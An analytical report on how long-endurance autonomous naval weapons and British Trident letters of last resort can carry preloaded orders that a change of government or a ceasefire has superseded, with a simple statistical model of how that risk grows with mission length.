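# Long-endurance autonomous weapons at sea and orders that go out of date

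## The weapons and the orders they carry

Some weapons can travel or wait at sea for days, weeks or years and then attack without any further human decision. They act on preloaded orders, which are the targets, area, period, rules and conditions that their operators stored in them before departure. Governments and wars keep changing while the weapons are at sea. Current authority is what the people now lawfully in charge would order, given what they know today. An order that current authority has changed or withdrawn is a superseded order, even if the weapon has not received the change.

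In an invented case, a navy sends an uncrewed submersible to a distant strait on 1 March, with orders to torpedo enemy warships there until the end of the month. On 8 March the two governments sign a ceasefire. On 12 March an enemy frigate, going home under the terms of that ceasefire, passes through the strait. Its engine noise matches the stored description, it is inside the stored area, and the stored end date is more than two weeks away. Unless a new order has reached the submersible since the signing, it fires, even though it is working properly and the officers made no mistake when they wrote its orders.

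The nearest recent parallel is Iran's mining of the Strait of Hormuz, which followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026. In April Washington and Tehran announced a two-week ceasefire. Four days later, according to Rediff's *Iran unable to reopen Hormuz as it fails to find mines*, the strait was still shut because Iran could not locate all the mines it had laid. That claim comes from US officials, via the New York Times. NDTV Profit's *Iran Can't Find Its Own Mines In The Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran could not find them because small-boat crews without a clear chain of command had laid them, kept no systematic record of their positions, and left some free to drift.

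The parallel is imperfect. Within hours of the truce, Iran closed the strait again in response to Israeli strikes on Lebanon, as The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz* recounts, so it is far from clear that Iran's leaders wanted the mines gone. Iran's Revolutionary Guards laid more mines in July after the truce collapsed, according to Herald Business' *Oil tanker explodes in Strait of Hormuz*, which makes it hard to tie any later explosion to the mines laid in March. Some of the explosions may not have been mine strikes at all. US Central Command said on 28 October that the main routes were clear and rejected Iranian reports of ships hitting mines, according to Shafaq News' *Iran* (2026). Iran's navy made another such report on 2 December, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026).

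Still, if the US officials are right, a state agreed to a truce while some of its live weapons were beyond its reach. Weapons laid earlier can also lead to renewed fighting. During a pause in the fighting in July, Iran claimed that a tanker had struck a mine. President Trump had recently threatened to attack Iranian infrastructure for every ship attacked in the strait. According to The Maritime Executive's *As Diplomacy Picks Up, Iran Claims Mine Strike on Ship*, it was unclear how he would treat a mine laid earlier.

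### The classes of weapon

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon with very simple electronics can meet this definition, and many that do use no artificial intelligence. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that, as a result, the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or where, or when. Most public argument is about which target it will strike, but for a weapon that stays at sea for a month, the timing matters at least as much.

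A naval mine is a self-contained explosive device that sits in the water until a ship or submarine sets it off. Contact mines go off when a hull touches them or comes very close. Influence mines have sensors that respond to a vessel's magnetic, acoustic, pressure or seismic signature. An influence mine seems to fit the wording of the American definition, since nobody intervenes between laying and explosion, but the directive expressly excludes mines.

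An uncrewed undersea vehicle is a submersible with no crew that follows a stored mission plan. Civil engineers distinguish remotely operated vehicles, which a pilot steers from a ship or a base, from autonomous ones. They still mostly use piloted vehicles, which account for over 75% of subsea deployments according to *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024). The problem of orders going out of date arises only with autonomous vehicles, because a pilot who learns of a ceasefire can stop. Navies call the largest of these extra-large uncrewed undersea vehicles. The problem is probably most serious for this class, because a bigger hull has room for more stored energy and more weapons. Unarmed survey craft don't raise the problem, and the American directive doesn't cover them.

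A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area before striking a target. In most models, an operator watches through the munition's camera, picks the target over a data link, and can change or abort the attack in flight. A few, such as Israel's Harpy, search for enemy radars and attack them with no human involved.

### How long each acts without contact

Loitering munitions stay in the air for minutes or hours. A small American model that a soldier carries in a backpack can loiter for fifteen minutes, Israel's Green Dragon for an hour and a half, and the American Phoenix Ghost for up to six hours. Other uncrewed aircraft last much longer (some have flown for 80 hours), but they cost more and their owners expect to get them back.

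How long an undersea vehicle can operate depends on its power supply. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that most run on batteries, fuel cells or other sources that need no air, and must return to base when these run down. Gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the ocean last far longer, but they are too slow and weak to follow a submarine. A reactor removes the fuel limit, but even a direct run can take days. By the same paper's calculation, Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed torpedo, would need about 57 hours to travel from the Barents Sea to New York, and the Russian government might be trying to end the war during that time.

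Mines last the longest. NDTV Profit reports that parts of some Second World War minefields still exist because they are too large and expensive to clear. UN experts think mines laid in the Red Sea during Yemen's civil war could endanger ships for up to ten years.

Weapons that operate for only hours barely raise the problem of outdated orders. If events that would make a government rewrite a given order came at random, once every thirty days on average (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one during a six-hour flight would be under 1%. It would be about 21% over a week, about 63% over a month, and almost 100% over ten years. Real events do not arrive so evenly, and they cluster around the negotiations that end wars, but the gap between six hours and a month is large enough that the comparison would hold even if the assumed rate were quite wrong.

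Two other things protect short missions. The officer who launched the munition is usually still on duty when it strikes, answers to the same government, and often has a working link to the munition. Limited fuel also ends the mission, even if the order has no expiry date. A moored mine can remain active for as long as its battery and explosive last, and a contact mine may not need a battery. An order can still go out of date during a short mission, as when a munition launched at eleven is still in flight when a ceasefire begins at noon, but in that case the operator knows the deadline before launch and can hold fire.

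### What a set of orders contains

Preloaded orders divide into six parts, and a different event can make each part out of date. The examples below come from the invented mission in the strait.

| Part of the order | In the example | An event that would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target description | Frigates with a certain engine sound | The enemy sells some of its frigates to a neutral state, or surrenders them |
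| Area | The strait and its approaches | The two governments open a safe corridor through it |
| Period | Until 31 March | The war ends on 8 March |
| Rules of engagement | Attack warships without warning | A new cabinet limits its forces to self-defence |
| Conditions for attack | Only ships heading for the open sea | The ceasefire obliges the enemy fleet to leave by that route |
| Behaviour on lost contact | Continue the mission | Peace talks open, and the government wants every weapon it cannot reach to stop |

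Rules of engagement are instructions from a government or commander that tell military units when they may use force and how much. Politicians tend to change these rules first, because doing so is easy and signals restraint. On a crewed ship, a short message is enough to change them. An autonomous submersible holds the rules only as stored settings, so a new rule has no effect until someone delivers it to the vessel.

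The target description goes out of date in a less obvious way. The Department of Defense distinguishes a specific target group, such as a particular flotilla, from a general class of targets, such as a model of tank. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon engages only a target or specific group chosen by an operator. Choosing a specific group is practical on a short mission, since the flotilla will be roughly where the operator last saw it. After three weeks the flotilla could be far away, so a long-endurance weapon will more often carry the description of a class. That description also covers ships that nobody had in mind. Several navies may operate the same type of frigate, and one of those navies may send its frigate into the strait on 20 March to help enforce the truce.

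Better sensors might partly help a weapon detect some of the events that make its orders out of date. A sudden return of merchant traffic, for example, would suggest that fighting had stopped, but this is weak evidence and an enemy could stage it. An influence mine responds to physical signatures such as a ship's magnetic field and noise, and a frigate's signatures are the same the day after a treaty as the day before. Sales, surrenders, safe corridors and changes of cabinet are facts about what people have agreed, and a weapon can get them only from a message.

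Behaviour on lost contact differs from the other five parts because it determines what the weapon does if that message doesn't arrive. The usual choices are to return home, wait, shut down or carry on. Horowitz and colleagues mention an automatic return home as a safeguard for uncrewed nuclear platforms on patrol, but caution that such measures cannot always guarantee control. This setting can also go out of date, for instance when the home port changes hands.

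Shortening the period for which an order is valid reduces every other risk, because the weapon no longer acts on outdated information about the target, the corridor or the cabinet once the order expires. However, the weapon also stops being useful sooner, and someone must go out and replace it or renew its orders.

### Misidentification, malfunction and obedience

A weapon can attack a ship that its government wants left alone for three quite different reasons, and public debate often runs them together.

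One kind of error is misidentification, in which the order is sound but the sensors, the software or the people reading them mistake one thing for another. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues report that humans had the final decision and trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars.

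A weapon can also depart from its orders because of a fault, a loss of control or an intruder. In 2007 a software malfunction caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. In 2011 a US RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and Iran obtained its technology. Neither case involved an attack, but both show how a machine can do something nobody ordered.

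The remaining reason is that the weapon faithfully carries out a superseded order, as in the strait on 12 March. The sensors identified the frigate correctly, and the software applied the stored rules exactly. The rest of this report concerns this kind of case, which official definitions don't fit well. The Department of Defense defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as designed, and the submersible performed as designed. The directive does list degraded communications among the causes of failure, so a recall message that was sent and never arrived might count, but if the designers never provided for recall, no function was lost. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets", but it doesn't specify whether their intention is judged at launch or at impact. The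 two readings almost always give the same answer on a six-hour mission but can differ on one that lasts a month.

Remedies for the other two problems do little about outdated orders, and some make them harder to correct. Better recognition software would have identified the frigate with more confidence, and better engineering would have made the torpedo more likely to stay on course. The clearest conflict is over communications. Cutting a vehicle's communications closes some of the routes a hacker could use, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, but it also prevents the navy from recalling the vehicle. A navy that worries most about intruders will therefore tend to build weapons that are hard to stop.

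When the causes are hard to separate, one can ask whether the attack would still have happened with perfect sensors and faultless software. If it would, and current authority would have forbidden it, the order was out of date. By this test, a Hormuz mine that drifted out of its field and hit a ship elsewhere would have departed from its orders, if its owners meant it to stay in place. If a mine stayed in place and sank a tanker after its owners had agreed to free passage, its order would be out of date. In the case of the Iranian claim of 2 December 2026, the order behind a mine that hit a tanker that morning, if one did, still stood. Al-Monitor reported that Iran was then still refusing to reopen the strait to normal shipping until Washington met its demands.

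## How orders go out of date during a mission

When the submersible in the strait met the frigate on 12 March, its order was eleven days old and had been wrong for four days, since the two governments signed their ceasefire. The navy can work out the order's age exactly because it knows when it last got a message through. Nobody could have known on 1 March when the ceasefire would be signed, but a simple model can roughly estimate how much of a mission a weapon is likely to spend under an order its government has dropped, and how quickly that time grows as missions get longer.

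### Age of information

Age of information is the time since headquarters generated the newest update that the weapon holds. The measure comes from communications engineering, where the early work concerned safety messages between cars. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the present time and u(t) is the timestamp on the newest update received.

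The age of a vehicle's orders rises by one day per day until a message arrives, then drops to however long that message took to arrive. If updates come every T days and take no time to arrive, the age repeatedly climbs from zero to T, so its average is T/2. A vehicle with weekly updates therefore has orders that are 3.5 days old on average and never more than seven. A constant delay adds to both numbers, so if headquarters needs a day to approve and transmit each update, the average is 4.5 days and the maximum is eight.

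An update's age is measured from when someone generates it. If a staff finished the orders five days before departure, the orders are already five days old when the vehicle leaves port. Strictly speaking, the mission lengths used below should then include those five days.

Irregular contact raises the average age of a vehicle's orders, even if the average number of updates per week stays the same. When updates arrive without delay, the average age is E[Y²] / (2E[Y]), where Y is the gap between one update and the next and E[·] means the average. Because the gap is squared, long gaps have a disproportionate effect. If gaps alternate between two days and twelve, the vehicle still averages one update a week, but the average age is 5.3 days, compared with 3.5 for regular weekly updates. If a vehicle misses half of its weekly updates at random, the average gap doubles from 7 days to 14, but the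 average age triples from 3.5 days to 10.5.

Sending more messages doesn't always keep orders current, and on a slow link, sending fewer can work better. Yates and colleagues point out that a source that transmits as fast as it can may fill the channel with a backlog, so that every update is already old when it arrives.

### Old orders that are still right

A sixty-day-old order may still be what the government wants if the war continues and the rules haven't changed. But an hour-old order can already be out of date if a ceasefire began half an hour ago.

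Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019) object in *The Age of Incorrect Information* that the ordinary measure of age keeps growing even while the receiver's information is accurate. Their alternative is zero while the receiver is right and otherwise counts the time since the receiver was last right. By this measure, the submersible's score was zero until the signing on 8 March and had reached four days when the frigate appeared.

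Researchers use "age" in different ways. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, a study of how search engines keep their copies of web pages current, Cho and Garcia-Molina use it for the time since the original page changed, and count it as zero while the copy is accurate. That is close to what Maatouk and colleagues call the age of incorrect information. From here on, "age" always means time since the last update, and "superseded time" means the time a weapon spends under a superseded order.

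An onboard clock can measure the age of the orders, but nothing on board can measure superseded time, because that requires the message that hasn't arrived. A designer can therefore build in a rule such as "stop attacking once the orders are ten days old", but not one that stops the weapon when its orders become wrong. Any safeguard based on age will sometimes stop a weapon that its government still wants to use, and sometimes stop one too late.

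Maatouk and colleagues think the penalty for each day a system holds wrong information should usually grow the longer the error lasts. Their example is a machine that overheats while its monitor shows a normal temperature, so the damage gets worse with time. This applies only partly to weapons. A torpedo does the same damage on the first day of a truce as on the sixtieth, but the number of ships at risk grows with time. If a ship that matches the stored description passes every ten days, thirty days under superseded orders expose about three ships, and adding up the days captures that. A growing penalty may still be partly justified, since the other side might forgive an attack in the first hours of a truce more readily than one in its third month.

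Superseded time also includes periods when the weapon's orders are stricter than the current ones. If a new cabinet loosens the rules of engagement and the weapon keeps applying the old ones, its order is just as out of date, but the likely result is a missed attack. Only changes that narrow or cancel permission to attack lead to the kind of sinking in the example.

### Why the time grows with the square of mission length

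Suppose that events that would change the order arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and that the timing of one event doesn't help predict the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it described changes to web pages well, in data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. Their finding doesn't establish whether it also describes government decisions.

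The chance that no such event has happened by time t is exp(−λt), so the chance of at least one during a mission of length D is

1 − exp(−λD).

Now suppose that the vehicle receives no updates at all. At any time t during the mission, the order is out of date if at least one event has already happened, which has probability 1 − exp(−λt). Adding up that probability over every moment from departure to the end of the mission gives the expected superseded time:

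D − (1 − exp(−λD)) / λ.

When λD is small, this is approximately λD²/2. Doubling the length of a mission therefore roughly quadruples the value, because the order is about twice as likely to change during the mission and, when it does, the weapon has on average twice as much time left.

The square law holds only while the mission is short compared with the usual time between changes. Once a change is almost certain, each extra day at sea adds almost one day of superseded time, and the curve approaches a straight line. The square law can't continue indefinitely because a weapon's orders can't be out of date for longer than the weapon has been at sea.

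### A worked example

Changes of prime minister in Britain give a rough value for λ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade* (2026) lists six prime ministers who stepped down after the Brexit referendum of June 2016, and The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK’s ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026) reports that the seventh took office in July 2026. Six changes in ten years gives a λ of 0.6 a year.

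At that rate, with no updates after departure, the model gives these figures:

| Mission length | Chance of at least one change | Expected superseded time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 0.7 days |
| 90 days | 14% | 6.3 days |
| 205 days | 29% | 31 days |

The longest mission is about seven times as long as the shortest, and its expected superseded time is more than forty times as great. The approximation λD²/2 gives 34.5 days for the 205-day mission, which is already somewhat high.

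In 71% of 205-day missions, the prime minister doesn't change, so no time is spent under a predecessor's order. In the other 29%, that time averages about 108 days, more than half the mission. The overall average of 31 days combines these two cases, so a planner who treats it as a modest and predictable error will misjudge the risk.

Updates limit how long the weapon keeps following an old order after a change of government, though they don't make such a change less likely. With an update every T days, each interval between updates acts as a short mission and adds about λT²/2 to the expected superseded time. There are D/T intervals, so the total is about λDT/2, which grows in proportion to the length of the mission rather than its square. Over 205 days, monthly updates cut the expected superseded time from 31 days to about 5. Weekly updates cut it to about 1.2 days and daily updates to about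 four hours, but each contact makes the weapon easier to detect.

Those figures assume regular updates. Cho and Garcia-Molina derive formulas for both regular and random updates. A copy refreshed at fixed intervals is accurate for a share (1 − exp(−r))/r of the time, where r is λT, while a copy refreshed at purely random moments with the same average interval is accurate for a share 1/(1 + r). With an average of one update a month and 0.6 changes a year, the copy is out of date 2.4% of the time if the intervals are fixed and 4.7% if they are random. A vehicle that gets its messages whenever conditions allow will therefore spend roughly twice as long under superseded orders as one that gets the same number on schedule.

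### Other events, and how their rates add up

Ceasefires, new rules of engagement, and the lapse of an operation's legal mandate can also make an order out of date. A mandate lapses, for instance, when a parliament authorizes force for six months and then declines to renew it. If these events occur independently, their rates add up, and the same formulas apply to the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country at war changes its leader 0.6 times a year, enters or leaves a ceasefire once a year, rewrites the relevant rules of engagement twice a year, and loses or changes a legal mandate 0.4 times a year, for a total of four events a year. A 30-day mission without updates then has a 28% chance of at least one event and would spend an average of 4.4 days under superseded orders. For a 90-day mission, the figures are 63% and 33 days, and for a 205-day mission, they are 89% and 123 days.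 With monthly updates, the 205-day mission would still spend about 30 days under superseded orders, and with weekly updates, about 7.6 days.

Four events a year may be about right for an active war. The Hormuz truce of April 2026 had collapsed by July. The truce and its collapse make at least two events in the first five months of that war, or roughly five a year, not counting changes in the rules given to individual units. We can't infer a general rate from one war, especially one chosen because its orders changed. Still, it suggests that changes of leader are probably a small part of the total for a weapon at sea during a war. The rate used earlier to compare loitering munitions with mines was one event every thirty days, or about twelve a year. That seems high by comparison, though perhaps not for the weeks around a peace negotiation.

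Adding the rates overstates the risk when several changes have a common cause. For example, a ceasefire normally brings new rules of engagement on the same day. A weapon that receives neither update has missed one event for the model's purposes, but a planner who enters both changes at their full rates counts it twice.

Mandates with a known end date are easier to handle. If a mandate runs out on 30 June, the staff can load that date as the end of the order's period, and the weapon needs no message to comply. Only an early withdrawal or an unexpected refusal to renew belongs in λ.

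### What the data on leaders show

Six events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if changes of prime minister happened at a constant rate, six in ten years would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.22 to 1.3 a year (at the 95% confidence level). The chance of a change during a 205-day mission could then be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

The choice of decade also inflates the count, because it begins with one change of prime minister, from David Cameron to Theresa May in July 2016, and ends with another in July 2026. Only five complete terms of office fall between those dates, which gives a rate of 0.5 a year and lowers the chance of a change within 205 days from 29% to about 24%. A longer period lowers it further. Tony Blair held office for ten years, according to CBS News' *Why the U.K. has had 6 prime ministers in 10 years*. At a constant rate of 0.6 changes a year,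 the chance of no change in a given ten-year period would be about one in 400, so the British rate has clearly not always been that high.

A broader estimate comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and records whoever actually held power, regardless of formal title. Rafael Trujillo gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 but continued to run the country, so the dataset treats him as its leader throughout. That choice makes sense here, because a change of title does not change the orders if the same person still gives them. It fits less well after a coup, when the person in power may not be lawfully in charge.

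Leaders in the dataset stayed in office for 1,523 days on average, or about 0.24 changes a year. The rate is nearly the same in a later edition, version 4.1. The software manual site RDocumentation lists 3,409 leader records in that version, and peacesciencer's *Archigos Yearly Leader Turnover*, the manual for a related table, lists 14,707 combinations of country and year. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.23 leaders per country per year. This is slightly too high as a rate of change because it includes each country's first recorded leader, who replaced nobody in the data. Version 4.1 also stops at the end of 2015, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, so it covers none of the British decade used above.

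If the leader changes 0.24 times a year, the 205-day mission has a 13% chance of a change of leader and spends an average of about 13 days under superseded orders. Both figures are less than half the British ones.

Leaders' time in office varied widely, with a mean of 1,523 days but a median of only 729. If leaders lost office at one constant rate, that mean would imply a median of about 1,056 days. The shortest-serving 5% would last up to 78 days, and the longest-serving 5% more than twelve and a half years. In Archigos, the shortest-serving 5% lasted less than three weeks and the longest-serving 5% more than 16 years. There are too many very short and very long terms to fit a single constant rate.

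One explanation is that changes come in bunches, so a country that has just lost one leader is likely to lose the next one soon. Another is that the dataset mixes stable and unstable countries, each with its own fairly steady rate. The pooled figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do imply that a navy should estimate λ for its own government and circumstances rather than use a world average.

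Goemans and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how often a new leader wants something different from the last one. They identified the leaders on each side in an earlier researcher's set of 122 repeated crises between the same countries. A settlement from an earlier crisis had a restraining effect on the next one only when the leaders had dealt with each other before. This historical pattern doesn't prove that new leaders caused the difference, but it suggests that commitments and policies are more personal than they would be in a model that treats states as continuous.

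### Where the model is wrong, and in which direction

The worked example's biggest overstatement is probably its assumption that every change of prime minister changes the weapon's orders. A successor from the same party, in the middle of a war, may well keep them all. If only one change in ten led to a new order for the weapon, λ would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, and the expected superseded time over 205 days would fall from 31 days to 3.4. A new prime minister may also take weeks to decide to change an order, and it isn't superseded until then.

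The model also assumes that an order, once wrong, stays wrong until an update arrives. But a truce can collapse, as the one over Hormuz did, and the old order to attack may then match the government's wishes again without an update. The count of superseded time should stop at that point. Ignoring such reversals makes the estimates too high, especially for long missions in wars with many short truces.

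The Poisson model spreads the risk evenly over the calendar, whereas a fixed election date concentrates it. The model therefore overstates the risk for a mission that ends before the vote and understates it for one still at sea when a new government takes over. Since planners know the date, they can shorten the mission or set the order to expire. Planners have less warning of changes in Britain. CBS News explains that a general election must take place there at least every five years, but a governing party can replace its leader at any time. Of the five changes of prime minister from 2016 to 2024, only one followed a general election, and Rishi Sunak had called that election early.

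Some unscheduled changes of leader come with a warning. Theresa May resigned in May 2019 (Irish Times) and left office in July (Council on Foreign Relations), so a navy had about two months to adjust the orders of any vehicle still in port. Liz Truss resigned after 44 days and left office after 49, which left five days. In neither case could a navy have updated the orders of a vehicle already at sea without a link.

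Her case also shows how changes bunch together. Boris Johnson left office in September 2022 and Truss in October, so a 90-day mission that began on 1 September would have spanned two changes of prime minister. For a given long-run rate, bunching leaves more quiet time between clusters, so a mission that starts on a random day is less likely to meet any change than the Poisson formula suggests. But navies are more likely to send out armed vehicles in a crisis, when governments fall and policies shift more often, and for those missions the formula gives too low a probability. A planner with good records of past changes could drop the Poisson assumption. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, work out the corresponding averages for copies of data when neither the changes nor the refreshes follow a Poisson process.

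War itself changes λ, and I would expect this to be the most serious error in any estimate based on peacetime politics.

For a weapon sent out during a war, a peacetime λ is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out ceasefires and wartime rules of engagement, which hardly arise in peacetime. Changes of government may raise the wartime rate further. Goemans and colleagues describe a theory that leaders at high risk of losing office are more inclined to start a war or keep one going, because they have little left to lose. If that is right, weapons will tend to be at sea when the government behind them is most likely to fall. The evidence is mixed at best, and Goemans and colleagues concede that decades of research have found only weak support for the idea that leaders turn to conflict when they are in trouble at home.

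## Changes of government while missile submarines are on patrol

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026 (LabourList, 2026). Britain always has at least one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol, and the one at sea that day almost certainly had a sealed letter from Starmer in its safe, telling the captain what to do if a nuclear attack destroyed the British government. Starmer could no longer order a launch, but his letter would probably stay aboard until the submarine came home.

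These documents, called letters of last resort, are preloaded orders on paper, and they show what can happen to such orders when a government changes during a mission. Unlike the invented submersible in the strait, the submarine can receive radio messages on patrol and has a crew who can think about their orders before acting on them.

### From the briefing to the safe

Only the prime minister can order the launch of Britain's nuclear missiles. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, explains why the government thought this was not enough. Britain is small, so a devastating strike might kill the prime minister and the ministers nominated to stand in, and wreck the equipment for sending a firing order. An enemy might be tempted to try this. Each prime minister therefore leaves a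 dormant written directive with the captain of every missile submarine, an arrangement the government made formally public only in 2008.

The process begins with a briefing. *'Grim briefings' on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM* (McKeon, 2024) reported that when Starmer took office, the cabinet secretary, who is Britain's most senior civil servant, and the chief of the defence staff would tell him in a secure room what a Trident missile can do, then leave him alone with paper and envelopes. *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare*, an Italian account of the 2026 handover in Il Post, adds that officers bring draft letters, which the prime minister can use or discard, and install a shredder for the leftover drafts and notes.

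The prime minister handwrites four copies of the same letter, one for each Vanguard-class submarine, and seals them. Officials take the letters to the naval base at Faslane in Scotland, where each goes into a safe inside another safe in the submarine's control room. Officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

The historian Peter Hennessy, whom McKeon cites, lists four typical orders the prime minister can give the captain: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine under an ally's command, or use his own judgment. Some accounts name the United States or Australia as the ally, while Il Post mentions Canada. The list has little official confirmation. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence replied to a freedom-of-information request that it held nothing on the options and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, according to 20 Working Days' *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse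 letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026).

Because of this secrecy, neither Burnham nor Starmer gets to read the other's letter. Unless the two men have discussed their letters, nobody can tell whether the one at sea on 20 July contradicted the new prime minister's wishes.

### What has to happen before a captain opens it

The most detailed public account of the checks is in a declassified 1983 brief on the Polaris submarines, which preceded the present Trident ones. The brief was written for whoever might become prime minister after that year's election, and Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes it at length. A Polaris captain was to open a first envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all Polaris and other naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope held instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet,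 the admiral in charge of the navy's ships and submarines, on when to open a second envelope from the prime minister.

Under this rule, four hours of silence only let the captain read the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter, and the letter might have told him not to fire. It isn't public whether the same limit applies to today's submarines. Gower writes only that the captain must complete a complex, exhaustive process with many stages that takes considerable time.

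One reported check was whether BBC Radio 4, Britain's main national speech station, was still on the air. Its long-wave signal carried much further than ordinary broadcasts, and several days without it would have suggested that something very serious had happened in Britain. The BBC ended the long-wave service in June 2026 because the transmitters needed replacing and too few people listened to justify the cost. Il Post reports that the navy's current procedures no longer include the station and rely on newer systems, including satellite signals.

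### Whose letter counts after a handover

Many accounts of the letters say that the old ones remain valid until new ones arrive. McKeon makes this claim in a news agency report of 5 July 2024 without attributing it to anyone. Readers could easily attribute it to Lord Butler, the cabinet secretary who briefed both John Major and Tony Blair, because the report also quotes him. Butler was explaining only that both men took time to think before writing their letters, possibly at the prime minister's country house.

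Hennessy gives firmer evidence that old letters stay aboard. He told McKeon that Blair had been "quite exercised" because a submarine had sailed just before Blair took office in 1997 and carried Major's letter for nearly three months. Hennessy's account does not establish whether the captain was still supposed to obey that letter.

The 1983 brief suggests the opposite. It told the prospective prime minister that Margaret Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative" and asked for a decision on new ones. An official document is normally better evidence than an unattributed sentence in a news report, but this one is over forty years old, concerns an earlier class of submarine, and is available here only as a quotation on a blog. Nobody had to act on it either, because Thatcher won the election.

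Both accounts may be partly right. A letter might lose its authority on the day its writer leaves office and still be the only letter in the safe. The captain would then need to be told that it has lapsed. The navy has the means to send such a message, since it can already signal changes in readiness and new target information to a submarine on patrol. It is not publicly known whether British procedure allows a radio message to cancel a letter.

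Sending a replacement by radio would be harder to reconcile with the present system, because only the prime minister is supposed to know what the letter says, and the staff who encode and transmit a new one might learn its contents. A bare cancellation would avoid that problem but could leave the submarine with no last-resort orders until it returned to port. The government also has a reason to leave an old letter in place. Gower argues that the letters deter because an enemy can't rule out an order to retaliate, whatever the prime minister has actually written. If so, Starmer's letter deters as well as Burnham's would.

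An old letter may also give the same order as the new one. Major, Blair and Gordon Brown have all said that their letters ruled out nuclear strikes on civilian targets, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. If that is right, the letter that bothered Blair in 1997 may have differed little from his own. The claim needs caution, though, because Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) found that only James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, had given any insight into his letters, and he hinted that he would have ordered retaliation. David Cameron has said he asked Major how he had approached the task, so some thinking may pass from one prime minister to the next.

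It is also unclear what counts as current authority once the government is dead. If Burnham had finished his letters and three of them were already in the safes of the submarines in port, his wishes would be on record, and a different instruction from Starmer would clearly be superseded. If Burnham was still making up his mind, there would be no newer decision to replace Starmer's. The captain would then have an instruction from Starmer, who had lost the right to give it, and no sign that his successor disagreed.

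### How long an old letter can stay at sea

Patrols have become much longer. A patrol in 1997 seems to have lasted roughly three months, because the submarine left just before the handover and carried the Major letter for nearly that long. Naval Gazing puts patrols in 2022 at about 130 days. Patrols that ended in March and October 2025 lasted 204 and about 203 days, and Forces News' *Record-breakers* reports that the one that ended in April 2026 set a record of 205 days.

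A submarine that sailed on 19 July 2026, the day before Burnham took office, and stayed out for 205 days would return on about 9 February 2027. Starmer's letter would have outlasted his time in office by more than six months. A letter can outlast its author's time in office by slightly more than one patrol, because a new prime minister may not write new letters immediately. If Burnham had taken two weeks to write his and a submarine had sailed on the thirteenth day, it would have carried Starmer's letter until late February.

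If a handover is equally likely on any day of a patrol, the old letter stays at sea for half a patrol on average after the handover. The last column below gives the expected share of a patrol that a submarine spends with a former prime minister's letter. It is based on the previous section's rate of 0.6 changes of prime minister a year and assumes that the submarine always sails with the current prime minister's letter.

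| Patrol length | Average time an old letter stays at sea after a handover | Share of patrol time with a former prime minister's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (roughly 1997) | 45 days | 7% |
| 130 days (roughly 2022) | 65 days | 10% |
| 205 days (2026) | 102 days | 15% |

If governments change at the same rate, lengthening patrols from three months to seven roughly doubles the share of patrols during which a change occurs. However long patrols last, a new prime minister can be almost certain that a predecessor's letter is at sea, because Britain always has a submarine on patrol. Officials can replace the letters on submarines in port as soon as the new ones reach Faslane, but they can't easily replace the letter on the patrolling submarine, which is the one most likely to be needed.

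Liz Truss, who held office for 49 days in 2022, may never have had a letter at sea. Naval Gazing found no clear answer but considered it unlikely that she did, given the length of patrols. If a submarine left about every 130 days, the chance that one left during her 49 days was about 38%, or slightly less if she did not write her letter immediately. If none left, the submarine on patrol when Rishi Sunak took over was still carrying a letter from Boris Johnson, Truss's predecessor.

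Swapping letters during a patrol may be physically possible, though Naval Gazing calls it obviously impossible. Cameron once had himself lowered from a helicopter onto a Vanguard-class submarine to see the safe that held his letter. But a submarine that surfaced to meet a helicopter during a patrol could reveal its position, which the patrol is meant to keep secret. The navy evidently would rather leave an old letter aboard than take that risk.

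### Live authority and sealed authority

A new British prime minister gains the power to launch the missiles on the first day in office, according to ABC News' *British PM's 1st day at 10 Downing St*. We can call this power live authority. To use it, the prime minister chooses among targeting options and approves a firing message, which contains codes for the chosen targets and the date and time of launch. The prime minister authenticates the message, staff encode it, and pairs of operators handle it at every stage. The message then travels to the submarine by radio, as a later section describes.

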